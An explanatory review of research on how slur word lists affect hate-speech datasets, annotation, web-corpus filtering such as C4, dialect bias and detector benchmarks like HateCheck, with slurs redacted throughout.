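Nearly half of the comments containing one of these severe slurs were not derogatory. The non-abusive share may be even larger, because the derogatory category includes people insulting themselves, as in "i look like a [f-slur]". Annotators also labelled comments containing several slurs by the most derogatory one.

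The annotators had by far the most trouble with reclaimed uses. Homonyms caused more disagreement than might be expected, partly because some commenters played on both meanings of a word. In one comment, a trans skateboarder asks friends whether they know why it is ironic to love skating "[t-slur]".

About 59% of comments with the f-slur or the t-slur were derogatory, compared with 38% of those with the n-word. Nearly all the rest of the n-word comments (about 62% of the total) were neither derogatory nor reclaimed. Roughly one in seven matches for the t-slur were homonyms that had nothing to do with transgender people, and these made up 96% of the homonyms found for all three slurs.

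Only about 20 of the comments with the n-word (0.16%) were reclaimed uses. This figure almost certainly understates how often Black people reclaim the word, because the researchers searched only for the "-er" spelling. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed said that speakers more often reclaim the "-a" spelling. In the tweets Holgate and colleagues studied, 86% of the uses of the "-a" spelling signalled group identity.

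### Why these are not rates for the whole web

The percentages depend on which communities the researchers chose. Derogatory comments were the majority in many hostile communities, a small minority in most supportive ones, and usually about half in general ones. Communities about cars had many homonyms, and askgaybros and rupaulsdragrace had many reclaimed uses.

Suppose that 80% of the uses of a slur are derogatory in hostile communities and 20% in supportive ones. A sample with equal numbers of uses from each would be 50% derogatory. If hostile communities produced nine-tenths of all uses, the true rate would be 74%. The 52% derogatory rate in Kurrek and colleagues' corpus could therefore be too high or too low for Reddit as a whole, and it is even weaker evidence about other websites.

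The same caution applies to comparing slurs, since the researchers chose a different set of communities for each. The n-word may have appeared less derogatory partly because of where they looked for it. The corpus is better evidence of how varied the harmless uses are, and of the kinds of community where each is likely to appear.

### What surrounding posts reveal

The labels are also less certain than the exact counts make them seem, because annotators saw each comment by itself. Kurrek and colleagues rechecked 100 comments that annotators had labelled as derogatory, all from a forum where trans people parody discussions of transgender topics. After looking at the full thread and each author's history, they disagreed with 44 of the labels. One comment, about being "stuck in [t-slur] reality", turned out to be by a transgender person.

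A parody forum is an unusually hard case, so the error rate for the whole corpus is probably much lower. But context also matters in more ordinary conversations. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, annotators labelled 8,018 tweets, first alone and then with the tweets that came before them. The number they considered abusive fell from 1,472 (18%) to 800 (10%).

When annotators read the conversation, the share of tweets they judged abusive was lowest, at 6%, for tweets with more than five earlier tweets in the conversation. Without context, annotators had judged only 14% of those tweets abusive, so long conversations may simply be friendlier. Still, the share fell by more than half when annotators read the conversation.

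### Disagreement inside the targeted group

Members of the targeted group are the ones who reclaim a slur, so an obvious way to identify reclaimed uses is to ask them to label posts. Chance and colleagues tried this with 300 posts, 100 each for the f-slur, "bitch" and the n-word. Six LGBTQIA+ people labelled the posts with the f-slur, nine women labelled those with "bitch", and six Black people labelled those with the n-word. The researchers recruited these labellers through groups for people who work in artificial intelligence.

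Annotators chose between two kinds of reclaimed use. In *pride reclamation*, speakers express pride in belonging to the group and treat the word as an acceptable name for it, as with "queer". "I'm a big black bitch and I love it!" could be an example, if the speaker is a Black woman. In *insular reclamation*, members use the word to express friendship with each other, as when friends greet each other with the n-word, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group.

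The posts did not identify their authors, so the researchers asked annotators to imagine one. For the question about reclamation, the imagined author was always a member of the group. Annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if a member had written it and then if an outsider had.

The table below gives annotator agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

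| | f-slur | "bitch" | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of answers** | | | |
| Insular reclamation | 41% | 24% | 58% |
| Pride reclamation | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| Report if a member wrote it | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Report if an outsider wrote it | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| **Agreement** | | | |
| Kind of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Whether the use is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whether to report a member | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
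| Whether to report an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators were about half as likely to want a post containing the f-slur or the n-word reported when they imagined that its author belonged to the targeted group. The difference was smaller for "bitch", which is now so common that companies use it in the names of restaurants and lip balm.

But the annotators rarely agreed about which posts were reclaimed. They all chose the same answer for only 3–7% of posts, nearly all of which they considered not reclaimed. They never all agreed that a post was an example of pride or of insular reclamation. Combining these two kinds raised full agreement to only 11–13%, so the distinction between them explains little of the disagreement.

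Some of the disagreement may come from the study's design. The annotators had no training, the posts had no context, and several annotators said they couldn't imagine a reclaimed use of some of the texts. Kurrek and colleagues' pairs of annotators agreed much more, scoring 0.60 on a similar measure. But they had practised together and discussed their differences, which may have taught them to apply the same rule without changing how they would react to a post. They too found reclaimed use the hardest category.

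Six to nine people can't represent a whole community, and Chance and colleagues don't claim they do. But even so few are enough to show that members of a group don't always give the same answer. Six different annotators might well have produced a different majority label for many of these posts.

The interviews suggest some reasons why annotators disagreed. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to a Beyoncé album and the other thought the tweet was nonsense. People who had grown up outside the United States had often first come across these words, or similar ones in their own language, in much more hostile settings.

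Readers also struggle to tell who is speaking. Veloso and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to label sentences containing queer slang and compared their answers with those of the project's main annotator. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 on whether the word had its slang meaning, 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful, and only 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group.

Even knowing the author's identity might not be enough to tell whether a slur is in-group speech, because people disagree about who belongs to the group. One trans person interviewed by Chance and colleagues said they did not reclaim the f-slur because they thought of it as a word for gay men who are not trans. An annotator who counts all LGBTQIA+ people as one group would treat a trans author's use of the word as in-group speech, but this interviewee would consider it an outsider's use.

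## What happens when a word list decides which text is collected or discarded?

A mistake in a word list spreads further when researchers use the list to build a dataset than when they use it to filter posts, because other teams train and test detectors on the same data for years. Saleem (2021), in *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities*, found that 30% of the papers at a 2018 workshop on abusive language used at least one of a few well-known datasets built with keywords. Developers of language models have instead used lists to discard web pages before training.

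### Collecting tweets with Hatebase

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built one of the most widely used datasets. They used Hatebase to find tweets worth labelling:

1. They searched Twitter for Hatebase's terms and found tweets by 33,458 users.
2. They downloaded everything available from those users, 85.4 million tweets in all.
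3. From these, they randomly chose about 25,000 tweets that contained a Hatebase term.
4. They paid crowd workers, members of the public who do small tasks online, to label each tweet. At least three workers judged each one, and the majority decided.

The list therefore selected the users first and then their tweets. Every tweet in the dataset should contain a listed term, but Yin and Zubiaga found 220 without one, probably because they used a different copy of Hatebase or matched words differently.

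The workers considered very few of the tweets hateful:

| Label | Majority agreed | All agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive but not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

The released file has a slightly higher share of hate speech, 1,430 of 24,783 tweets (5.8%). Davidson and colleagues attribute the low share to Hatebase's imprecision. Hatebase's terms included "charlie" and "bird", which brought in plainly harmless tweets.

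The 76% is the share of tweets that most workers considered offensive but not hateful. Franzese and colleagues cite it as a false-positive rate for keyword matching, which would be the share of all non-hateful tweets that the list flags. That rate can't be calculated from this dataset, because the researchers kept only tweets that matched the Hatebase list. The list's precision was about 5%. Roughly 95% of the matches were not hate speech, so the misquoted figure understates how often they were wrong.

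Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to use a lexicon choose a small, precise one over a larger one with higher recall, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase. A shorter list wastes less of the annotators' time but collects a narrower range of hate speech. The researchers seem aware of this, since they also call for training data that is hateful without containing particular keywords.

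Gao and colleagues relied most heavily on a short list, using their 20 starting slurs both to collect tweets and to label them in place of annotators. A classifier trained on such data has no examples of those slurs in harmless tweets.

### Starting with a random sample

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, used word lists to select only part of their sample. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over 11 days in spring 2017 and removed spam, retweets and tweets not in English. They then chose 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that were likely to be abusive. Each added tweet had to contain a word from Hatebase or No Swearing, and a sentiment analysis program had to rate it as strongly negative.

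Researchers call this method *boosted random sampling*. Davidson's method is an example of *biased sampling*, which starts with a search and has no random part. The random part is useful because it gives a classifier examples of ordinary tweets, including those a search for slurs would miss.

Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones. Almost half of the workers' judgments on the two sets combined were "abusive" or "hateful", but the random tweets contributed only about 4 percentage points to that share. That works out to about 8% of the judgments on random tweets and roughly 90% of those on boosted tweets.

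The paper's 4% figure cannot be the share of judgments on random tweets that were abusive or hateful, although the wording could also mean that. Across all 80,000 tweets, 18.5% of judgments were abusive or hateful. Even if every judgment on the boosted tweets had been abusive or hateful, the rate for random tweets would have to be about 7% to produce that total.

The version of Founta that later researchers use has 99,996 tweets, and about 32% of them have one of the two labels. Founta and colleagues had planned to add more boosted tweets, which would explain the increase. If so, the larger version is less like ordinary Twitter than the one their paper describes.

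### When topics become signals of abuse

Another way to avoid depending on slurs is to search for phrases that aren't offensive in themselves, such as "you are" and "gun control" in AbuseEval. According to Yin and Zubiaga, its tweets also come from searches for "MAGA" and from replies to far-right news. Only 15% of the tweets contain a keyword, so the dataset can include much more implicit abuse.

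If text is collected by searching for topics, a classifier may learn to treat the topic as a sign of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found an example in the Waseem dataset. Its compilers had searched for 17 terms likely to occur near abuse, and the results included many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, nearly all of the top ten words were slurs or swear words.

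Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem dataset and gave it 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers found that at most 5% were. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, its precision on this sample would have been at most about 7%.

They also trained and tested classifiers on the Waseem dataset after removing certain words. Removing 25 topic words lowered the F1 score from 80 to 75, and removing the 17 search terms lowered it to 76. Some of the classifier's apparent skill therefore came from words that reflected how the researchers had found the tweets.

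The same thing happened in other datasets. In one, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse because antisemitic posts repeated the claim that Jews control the American media. In another, common Arabic first names predicted abuse. No slur lexicon would contain these words, so removing slurs from the search terms doesn't prevent the problem. AbuseEval could have a similar weakness because its search terms included "gun control" and "MAGA", although another term, "you are", is too general to tie the data to one topic.

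Wiegand and colleagues then compared six datasets, using the lexicon of abusive words from their earlier research to estimate how much of the abuse was explicit. They trained the same kind of classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The last column of this table is the average of those five scores:

| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the others |
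|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Boosted random | 77% | 88 | 70 |
| Founta | Boosted random | 76% | 87 | 69 |
| Razavi | Boosted random | 65% | 83 | 66 |
| Warner | Biased | 51% | 72 | 55 |
| Waseem | Biased | 44% | 80 | 58 |
| Kumar | Biased | 33% | 70 | 63 |

All six classifiers did worse on unfamiliar data, and the performance of the one trained on Waseem dropped the most. The datasets come from different websites, including Wikipedia and Facebook, so sampling may not explain all of the differences. The comparison between Founta and Waseem is more convincing because both come from Twitter.

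Biased sampling produced more implicit abuse in these six datasets but almost none in Davidson. The search terms account for the difference, since searching for slurs finds explicit abuse, while searching for contentious topics finds many forms of hostility, including implicit abuse.

A search can also collect posts mostly from a few people. In the Waseem dataset, two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can score well on such data by learning to recognise one person's writing style. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random tweets that contain suspicious topic words such as "football", since most tweets about football aren't sexist.

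### The same search on three websites

The text collected depends as much on the website as on the search terms. Saleem searched 4chan, Reddit and Twitter for the same nine slurs against women, ethnic groups and LGBT people. He took 100 random posts for each slur from each site, 2,700 in total, and labelled them with the categories that he, Kurrek and Ruths had developed for Reddit comments.

| | 4chan | Reddit | Twitter |
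|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 97% | 59% | 67% |
| Homonym | 1% | 21% | 19% |
| Reclaimed | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Other non-derogatory use | 1% | 16% | 10% |

A researcher who collected slurs only from 4chan would have almost no harmless uses to train a classifier on. But Saleem chose two 4chan boards because they were known to be toxic, and sampled Reddit and Twitter site-wide. The table therefore compares two hostile communities with two general websites, and other parts of 4chan might look different.

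The share of derogatory posts also varied widely by slur. About 95% of the posts with "bitch" were derogatory, compared with half of those with a slur for Jewish people. In nearly all the other posts with that second slur, the word was a homonym, such as the nickname of the baseball player Kiké Hernández or a misspelling of "like". On Twitter, 30% of the derogatory posts used the slur to sexualise somebody, often in the title of a pornographic video. Annotators could reasonably label these posts as abuse, but a classifier trained on them might recognise pornography better than it recognises arguments.

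Saleem labelled all the posts himself, and 100 posts per slur and site is a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the differences between the most and least derogatory slurs are too large to be sampling error. Two equally careful searches can therefore produce datasets containing quite different kinds of speech.

### How instructions change the labels

After researchers collect the posts, annotators decide which are abusive, and the instructions they receive affect how much weight they give to keywords. Davidson and colleagues gave annotators a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it, asked them to consider the context, and warned that even a very offensive word didn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech.

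Some workers apparently overlooked the warning. They labelled two tweets as hate speech, one that called curiosity a "bitch" and one that objected to the name of the Washington Redskins football team. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers were skimming and picked out words that looked hateful. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite later research that questioned 10–15% of the labels in this dataset and in a collection of Wikipedia comments.

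Founta and colleagues gave shorter definitions, describing abusive language as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language "using profanity" that can show contempt or "intense emotion". A worker who took this literally could label a furious complaint about a broken phone as abusive. In the final round, workers had only four labels to choose from (abusive, hateful, normal and spam), with no separate label for tweets that were rude but harmless.

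Yin and Zubiaga noticed the effect on reclaimed slurs. Founta's workers labelled a tweet as hateful although its author was using the n-word in a reclaimed sense, to remark cheerfully about doing well without certain people. Davidson's workers consistently labelled similar tweets as offensive, which is a milder mistake if the authors were using the word among friends.

The workers' backgrounds may have contributed. Of those who labelled the Founta dataset, 48% came from Venezuela and fewer than 10% from the United States. Many of them had probably never heard Black Americans use the word with each other. They also saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation or any information about its author.

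For AbuseEval, crowd workers first judged whether tweets were offensive, and experts later used a decision tree to judge which of the offensive ones were abusive. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that members of the public rely on keywords more than experts do. That seems likely, but the datasets also differ in their search terms and definitions, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

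### Keyword-intensive and keyword-dependent datasets

Yin and Zubiaga call a dataset *keyword-intensive* if many of its texts contain a keyword, and *keyword-dependent* if its labels are strongly associated with whether a text contains one. Neither property implies the other. If every tweet in a dataset contained a slur, the dataset would be as keyword-intensive as possible, but the presence of a slur wouldn't help predict a tweet's label.

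To measure dependence, they used the chi-squared statistic, which compares the actual numbers with those we would expect if keywords and labels were unrelated. In AbuseEval, 14.6% of all tweets contain a keyword. If there were no relationship, about 14.6% of the 2,927 abusive tweets would contain one, or 426. The actual number is 764. Chi-squared squares each such difference, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results for all six combinations of keyword and label:

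χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The result can't be compared directly between datasets, because it grows with their size. A dataset with twice as many tweets in the same proportions would have twice the chi-squared. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here, n is the number of tweets and k is the number of rows or columns in the table of counts, whichever is smaller. The table has two rows (keyword and no keyword) and three columns (abuse, offensive and normal), so k − 1 is 1 and V is √(χ² / n). V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible association). For AbuseEval, V is √(1,831 / 14,100), or about 0.36.

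| | AbuseEval | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a keyword | 15% | 99% | 32% |
| Chi-squared | 1,831 | 619 | 57,343 |
| Number of tweets | 14,100 | 24,783 | 99,996 |
| Cramér's V | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Normal tweets among those with a keyword | 28% | 16% | 17% |
| Normal tweets among those without | 74% | 78% | 92% |

Chi-squared is 31 times as large for Founta as for AbuseEval, but Cramér's V is only about twice as large. The three datasets rank in the same order on both measures. Founta is the most keyword-dependent and Davidson the least, although Davidson is the most keyword-intensive.

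Davidson's V is low mainly because only 220 of its tweets lack a keyword. Even if all 220 had been normal, V would have reached only 0.21. The low V doesn't mean that the annotators ignored keywords, since tweets without a keyword were almost five times as likely to be normal as tweets with one, a larger ratio than in AbuseEval.

Yin and Zubiaga attribute Founta's high V to crowd workers who based their labels on keywords, which is plausible given the definitions those workers received. But the sampling method would have produced a strong association anyway. Every boosted tweet contains a listed word and is strongly negative, so most would probably count as abusive or offensive even to a careful annotator. Most random tweets contain no listed word and are normal. Combining the two groups makes keywords look like a better guide to abuse than they are on Twitter as a whole.

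The Davidson dataset has only 22 tweets with implicit hate speech, far too few for a classifier to learn from. The Founta dataset has 2,292, but a classifier can improve its score on it by treating keywords as proof of abuse.

Searching for keywords also changes the balance between abuse and offensive language. Of the tweets that were either abusive or offensive, 63% were abusive in AbuseEval, 15% in Founta and 7% in Davidson. Yin and Zubiaga explain that abuse is less likely than offensive language to contain keywords, so a keyword search adds more offensive language than abuse. The definitions must account for part of the gap, since "abuse" means only hate speech in Founta and Davidson. Still, searching for slurs to find more hate speech may mostly add swearing to a dataset.

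### African American English

Some words on slur and profanity lists are common in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's Perspective service, which scores how toxic a text is, gave the first sentence 95% and the second 6%.

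They then checked whether the labels in Davidson and Founta had a similar bias. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's vocabulary, how likely the tweet was to be in African American English. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, this estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in Davidson and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in Founta. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta.

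Some of this association probably comes from a few words. Terms such as "ass" and the "-a" spelling of the n-word lead the program to identify a tweet as African American English and annotators to call it offensive. Searching with Hatebase strengthens the association because it selects only the tweets in this dialect that contain listed words. A classifier trained on the results would rarely see the dialect in tweets about ordinary topics.

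Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and counted the tweets that it wrongly labelled as offensive or abusive:

| Trained and tested on | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly labelled offensive | 46% | 9% |
| Founta: wrongly labelled abusive | 26% | 4.5% |

"White-aligned" here means that a tweet's vocabulary resembles that of areas with many white residents. The researchers counted a flag as correct whenever it matched the annotators' label, so if annotators were too quick to call African American English offensive, the real gap is larger than the table shows.

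The bias also appeared with new tweets. Sap and colleagues ran the Davidson classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, and it was 1.5 times as likely to label those by Black authors as offensive. This comparison doesn't require guessing anyone's dialect, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the problem isn't limited to these two.

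Next, Sap and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help. They took 1,351 tweets from Davidson and Founta and collected five new judgments on each under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet. Another was told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

| | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
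|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell by about a fifth when they were told the dialect, and by more than a quarter when they were asked about race. Only the question about race clearly changed how often the workers themselves were offended.

This is good evidence that the labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but weaker evidence that the new labels are more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. To find out which labels were right, the researchers would have needed to compare them with the judgments of people who speak the dialect.

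### Discarding web pages

The best-documented case of using a word list to filter a language model's training text is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a huge collection of web pages that Google researchers used to train the T5 model. They started with a copy of the web from April 2019 and removed pages that were too short, contained placeholder text or weren't in English. They also removed every page containing any word on Shutterstock's Dirty Words list.

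The rule doesn't account for how often a word appears or what it means in context. The list includes "sex" as well as severe slurs, so a single mention of sex education would remove a long article about schools.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word filter to find out what it had removed:

| | Without the word filter | With it | Removed |
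|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 30 million (8%) |
| Tokens (words and punctuation marks) | 198 billion | 156 billion | 42 billion (21%) |

The filter removed a much larger share of the text than of the pages, because the pages it removed were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept. This is partly because a rule based on a single match is more likely to remove a long page, whatever its subject. If a listed word appeared harmlessly once in every 10,000 words, a 430-word page would have about a 4% chance of containing one, and a 1,400-word page about a 13% chance.

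Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and baby care. Some consisted of hate speech, so the other 69% of pages were not all harmless. But the filter, which was meant to remove offensive pages, clearly removed a lot of ordinary information too.

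### Whose pages the filter removed

Dodge and colleagues checked 22 kinds of identity term and found that words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were the most strongly associated with removal. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned these words. Of the pages mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, compared with 36% for "gay". These pages included discussions of same-sex marriage and dating, but most of the sample was the kind of text the filter was meant to catch. The sample is too small for precise estimates.

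They also estimated each page's dialect with the same kind of program that Sap and colleagues used:

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Pages in African American English were almost seven times as likely to be removed by the word list as pages in white-aligned English. The program that identified dialect was trained on tweets, so it may be less reliable on web pages, which are usually longer and more formal. It estimates the dialect of the text, not the race of the author, and many Black authors write in standard English.

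African American English would be very rare in C4 even without the word-list filter, but the filter makes it rarer. The dialect makes up only 0.07% of the pages left after filtering. The filter removed two-fifths of the pages in the dialect, so the share would have been about 0.11% without it.

Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text by and about minorities. They didn't test this by training one model on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text, so the size of the effect is unknown. The filter did have a small effect on T5's vocabulary of word fragments, which its developers built from the filtered pages. The word "sex" never appeared in those pages, so T5 splits it into two pieces, "s" and "ex".

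The filter could also make moderation harder. A model pretrained on few harmless discussions of slurs may then be trained on a dataset such as Davidson, where about 84% of the tweets with a keyword are labelled offensive or hateful. Harmless uses of these words would be under-represented in both sources. The filter also leaves hostile pages in the training data if they contain no listed word.

Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to filter web pages with word lists. They also published a version of C4 that includes the pages the word filter had removed. Despite this advice, Dirty Words was still in wide use in 2026, according to Chandhiramowuli and colleagues. They were describing filtering in general, however, so it remains unclear how many recent language models were trained on text filtered with the list. Anyone who trains a model on the standard version of C4 is still using text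 selected by the 2019 filter, even if they have never seen the list.

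## How do detectors treat slurs used without abuse?

A word filter flags every harmless use of a listed word. Trained classifiers and language models can also use the rest of the text, and they have become much better at recognising harmless swearing and quotation. The evidence that they have improved on reclaimed slurs is much weaker.

### Classifiers trained on keyword-heavy data

Yin and Zubiaga tested how the keywords in a dataset affect a classifier trained on it. They trained the language model BERT on the AbuseEval, Davidson or Founta dataset to label tweets as abusive, offensive or normal.

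When a normal tweet contained a keyword, the classifiers sometimes labelled it offensive and, less often, abusive. That mistake is likely because offensive tweets contain keywords more often than abusive tweets do in all three datasets.

Classifiers made this mistake least often on Davidson, the least keyword-dependent of the three datasets, and most often on Founta, the most keyword-dependent. Nearly all of Davidson's normal tweets contain a keyword, so a classifier has to learn other signs that a tweet is harmless. Founta has more harmless tweets with keywords than Davidson does, so the number of such tweets can't explain the difference.

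The classifier trained on Davidson sometimes labelled normal tweets without any keyword as offensive, which the other two classifiers seldom did. A classifier can also have a low overall error rate but a high one for some authors, as Sap and colleagues found with African American English in the same dataset.

Yin and Zubiaga then tested each classifier on the other datasets. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Here it is on a scale of 0 to 100:

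| Trained on | Tested on AbuseEval | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 63.4 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Davidson | 47.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| Founta | 54.4 | 58.2 | 73.8 |
| Both of the other datasets | 57.1 | 57.7 | 64.0 |

The classifier trained on Davidson scored 75.2 on that dataset but only 47.7 on AbuseEval. Part of the drop is because AbuseEval is harder, as even a classifier trained on it scored only 63.4. Training on Davidson instead of AbuseEval therefore accounts for about 16 points of the drop. Some of those 16 points are due to the datasets' different definitions of abuse.

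The classifiers trained on Davidson and Founta handled harmless tweets with keywords better when tested on AbuseEval than the AbuseEval classifier did when tested on Davidson and Founta, a strength the overall scores don't show. They had seen many more keywords in training. But they did worse on abusive and offensive tweets without keywords. All the classifiers missed such tweets more often than they wrongly flagged harmless tweets with keywords.

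### HateCheck's paired tests

A classifier can score well on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data by learning that source's quirks. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote their own test sentences for *HATECHECK*. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

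HateCheck has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 groups, of which 18 contain hate speech and 11 contain harmless sentences. Each harmless sentence was written to differ as little as possible from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A detector that relies on a single word should misclassify one sentence in such a pair. Five trained annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others made from the same templates.

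They tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on Davidson and one on Founta, and two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are the shares of cases each got right in the tests most relevant to keywords:

| Test | Example | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs | "You are just a [slur] to me." | 144 | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
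| Reclaimed slurs | "I'm the freshest [n-word] in the room." | 81 | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Harmless homonyms | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 30 | 67% | 70% | 63% | 33% |
| Hateful profanity | "These [group] should shut the f\*ck up once and for all." | 140 | 83% | 73% | 100% | 1% |
| Harmless profanity | "I wish someone could get me the f\*ck out of here." | 100 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
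| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |

None of the four detectors flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones. Perspective flagged 66% of the hateful slurs and 72% of the reclaimed ones, while SiftNinja flagged 50% and 81%. The comparison is inexact because the two tests may not use the same slurs in the same proportions, but a detector that could distinguish the two uses would flag hateful slurs far more often than reclaimed ones.

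SiftNinja behaved most like a slur list. It flagged only 9% of the hateful cases in HateCheck but two-thirds of the harmless homonyms of slurs.

The results for profanity are much better, and Röttger and colleagues take them as evidence that the two BERT classifiers and Perspective can distinguish hateful from harmless uses of a swear word. A simpler explanation for the BERT classifiers is that they could be reacting to the name of a group, which the hateful examples include and the harmless ones generally don't. The classifier trained on Davidson seems to react this way, because it also flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of [group]". Perspective flagged only 16% of those, so its profanity results are better evidence that it can distinguish the two uses.

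The average for reclaimed slurs also hides large differences between words:

| Reclaimed word | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word, "-a" spelling | 19 | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| f-slur, long and short forms | 32 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| queer | 15 | 0% | 73% | 80% | 0% |
| bitch | 15 | 100% | 93% | 73% | 100% |

A detector that gets nearly every case right for one word and every case wrong for another does not recognise reclamation. The classifier trained on Davidson probably scored 89% on the n-word because of its training labels. Davidson's crowd workers tended to label friendly uses of that spelling as offensive, and the researchers merged "offensive" into "not hateful" before training. The classifier could therefore label these uses correctly without recognising that they were friendly.

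HateCheck is better at revealing a detector's weaknesses than at proving its strengths, as its creators acknowledge. Its test sentences average nine words and include no surrounding conversation or information about the author. A detector that passes may still fail on real posts, which are often harder to interpret than test sentences such as "I'm the freshest [n-word] in the room".

### The same tests in other languages

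In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Polish. They found that a multilingual classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts was overly sensitive to key words and phrases in every language. Harmless profanity was the only kind of non-hateful sentence it classified better than chance in all ten, with accuracy from 57% in Hindi to 99% in Spanish. It correctly classified fewer than 10% of the Arabic sentences that referred to hate speech to condemn it.

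The multilingual version omits the tests for reclaimed slurs and homonyms because most of the languages had no direct equivalents of the English examples, so it can't show how detectors handle either in those languages. The MultiPride contest began to fill this gap in 2026 by asking teams to identify reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. One entrant's paper, *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), gives the main difficulties as a shortage of data, very few reclaimed examples within it, and differences in how speakers of each language reclaim words.

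### Adding information about the author

HateCheck's sentences don't identify their authors, although the author's identity often determines whether a slur is abusive. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors improve when given the author's identity.

The QueerReclaimLex dataset is built from 109 slur-containing tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. In each tweet, the slur was replaced with eight different words in turn, including "queer", the f-slur and the t-slur. Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two for each sentence, judged whether the sentence would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and whether it would be harmful if an outsider had.

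The annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful if they came from a member of the group and 82.4% harmful if they came from an outsider. Part of that gap came from the instructions, because most of the kinds of harm they listed, such as using a slur pejoratively, counted only when they came from an outsider.

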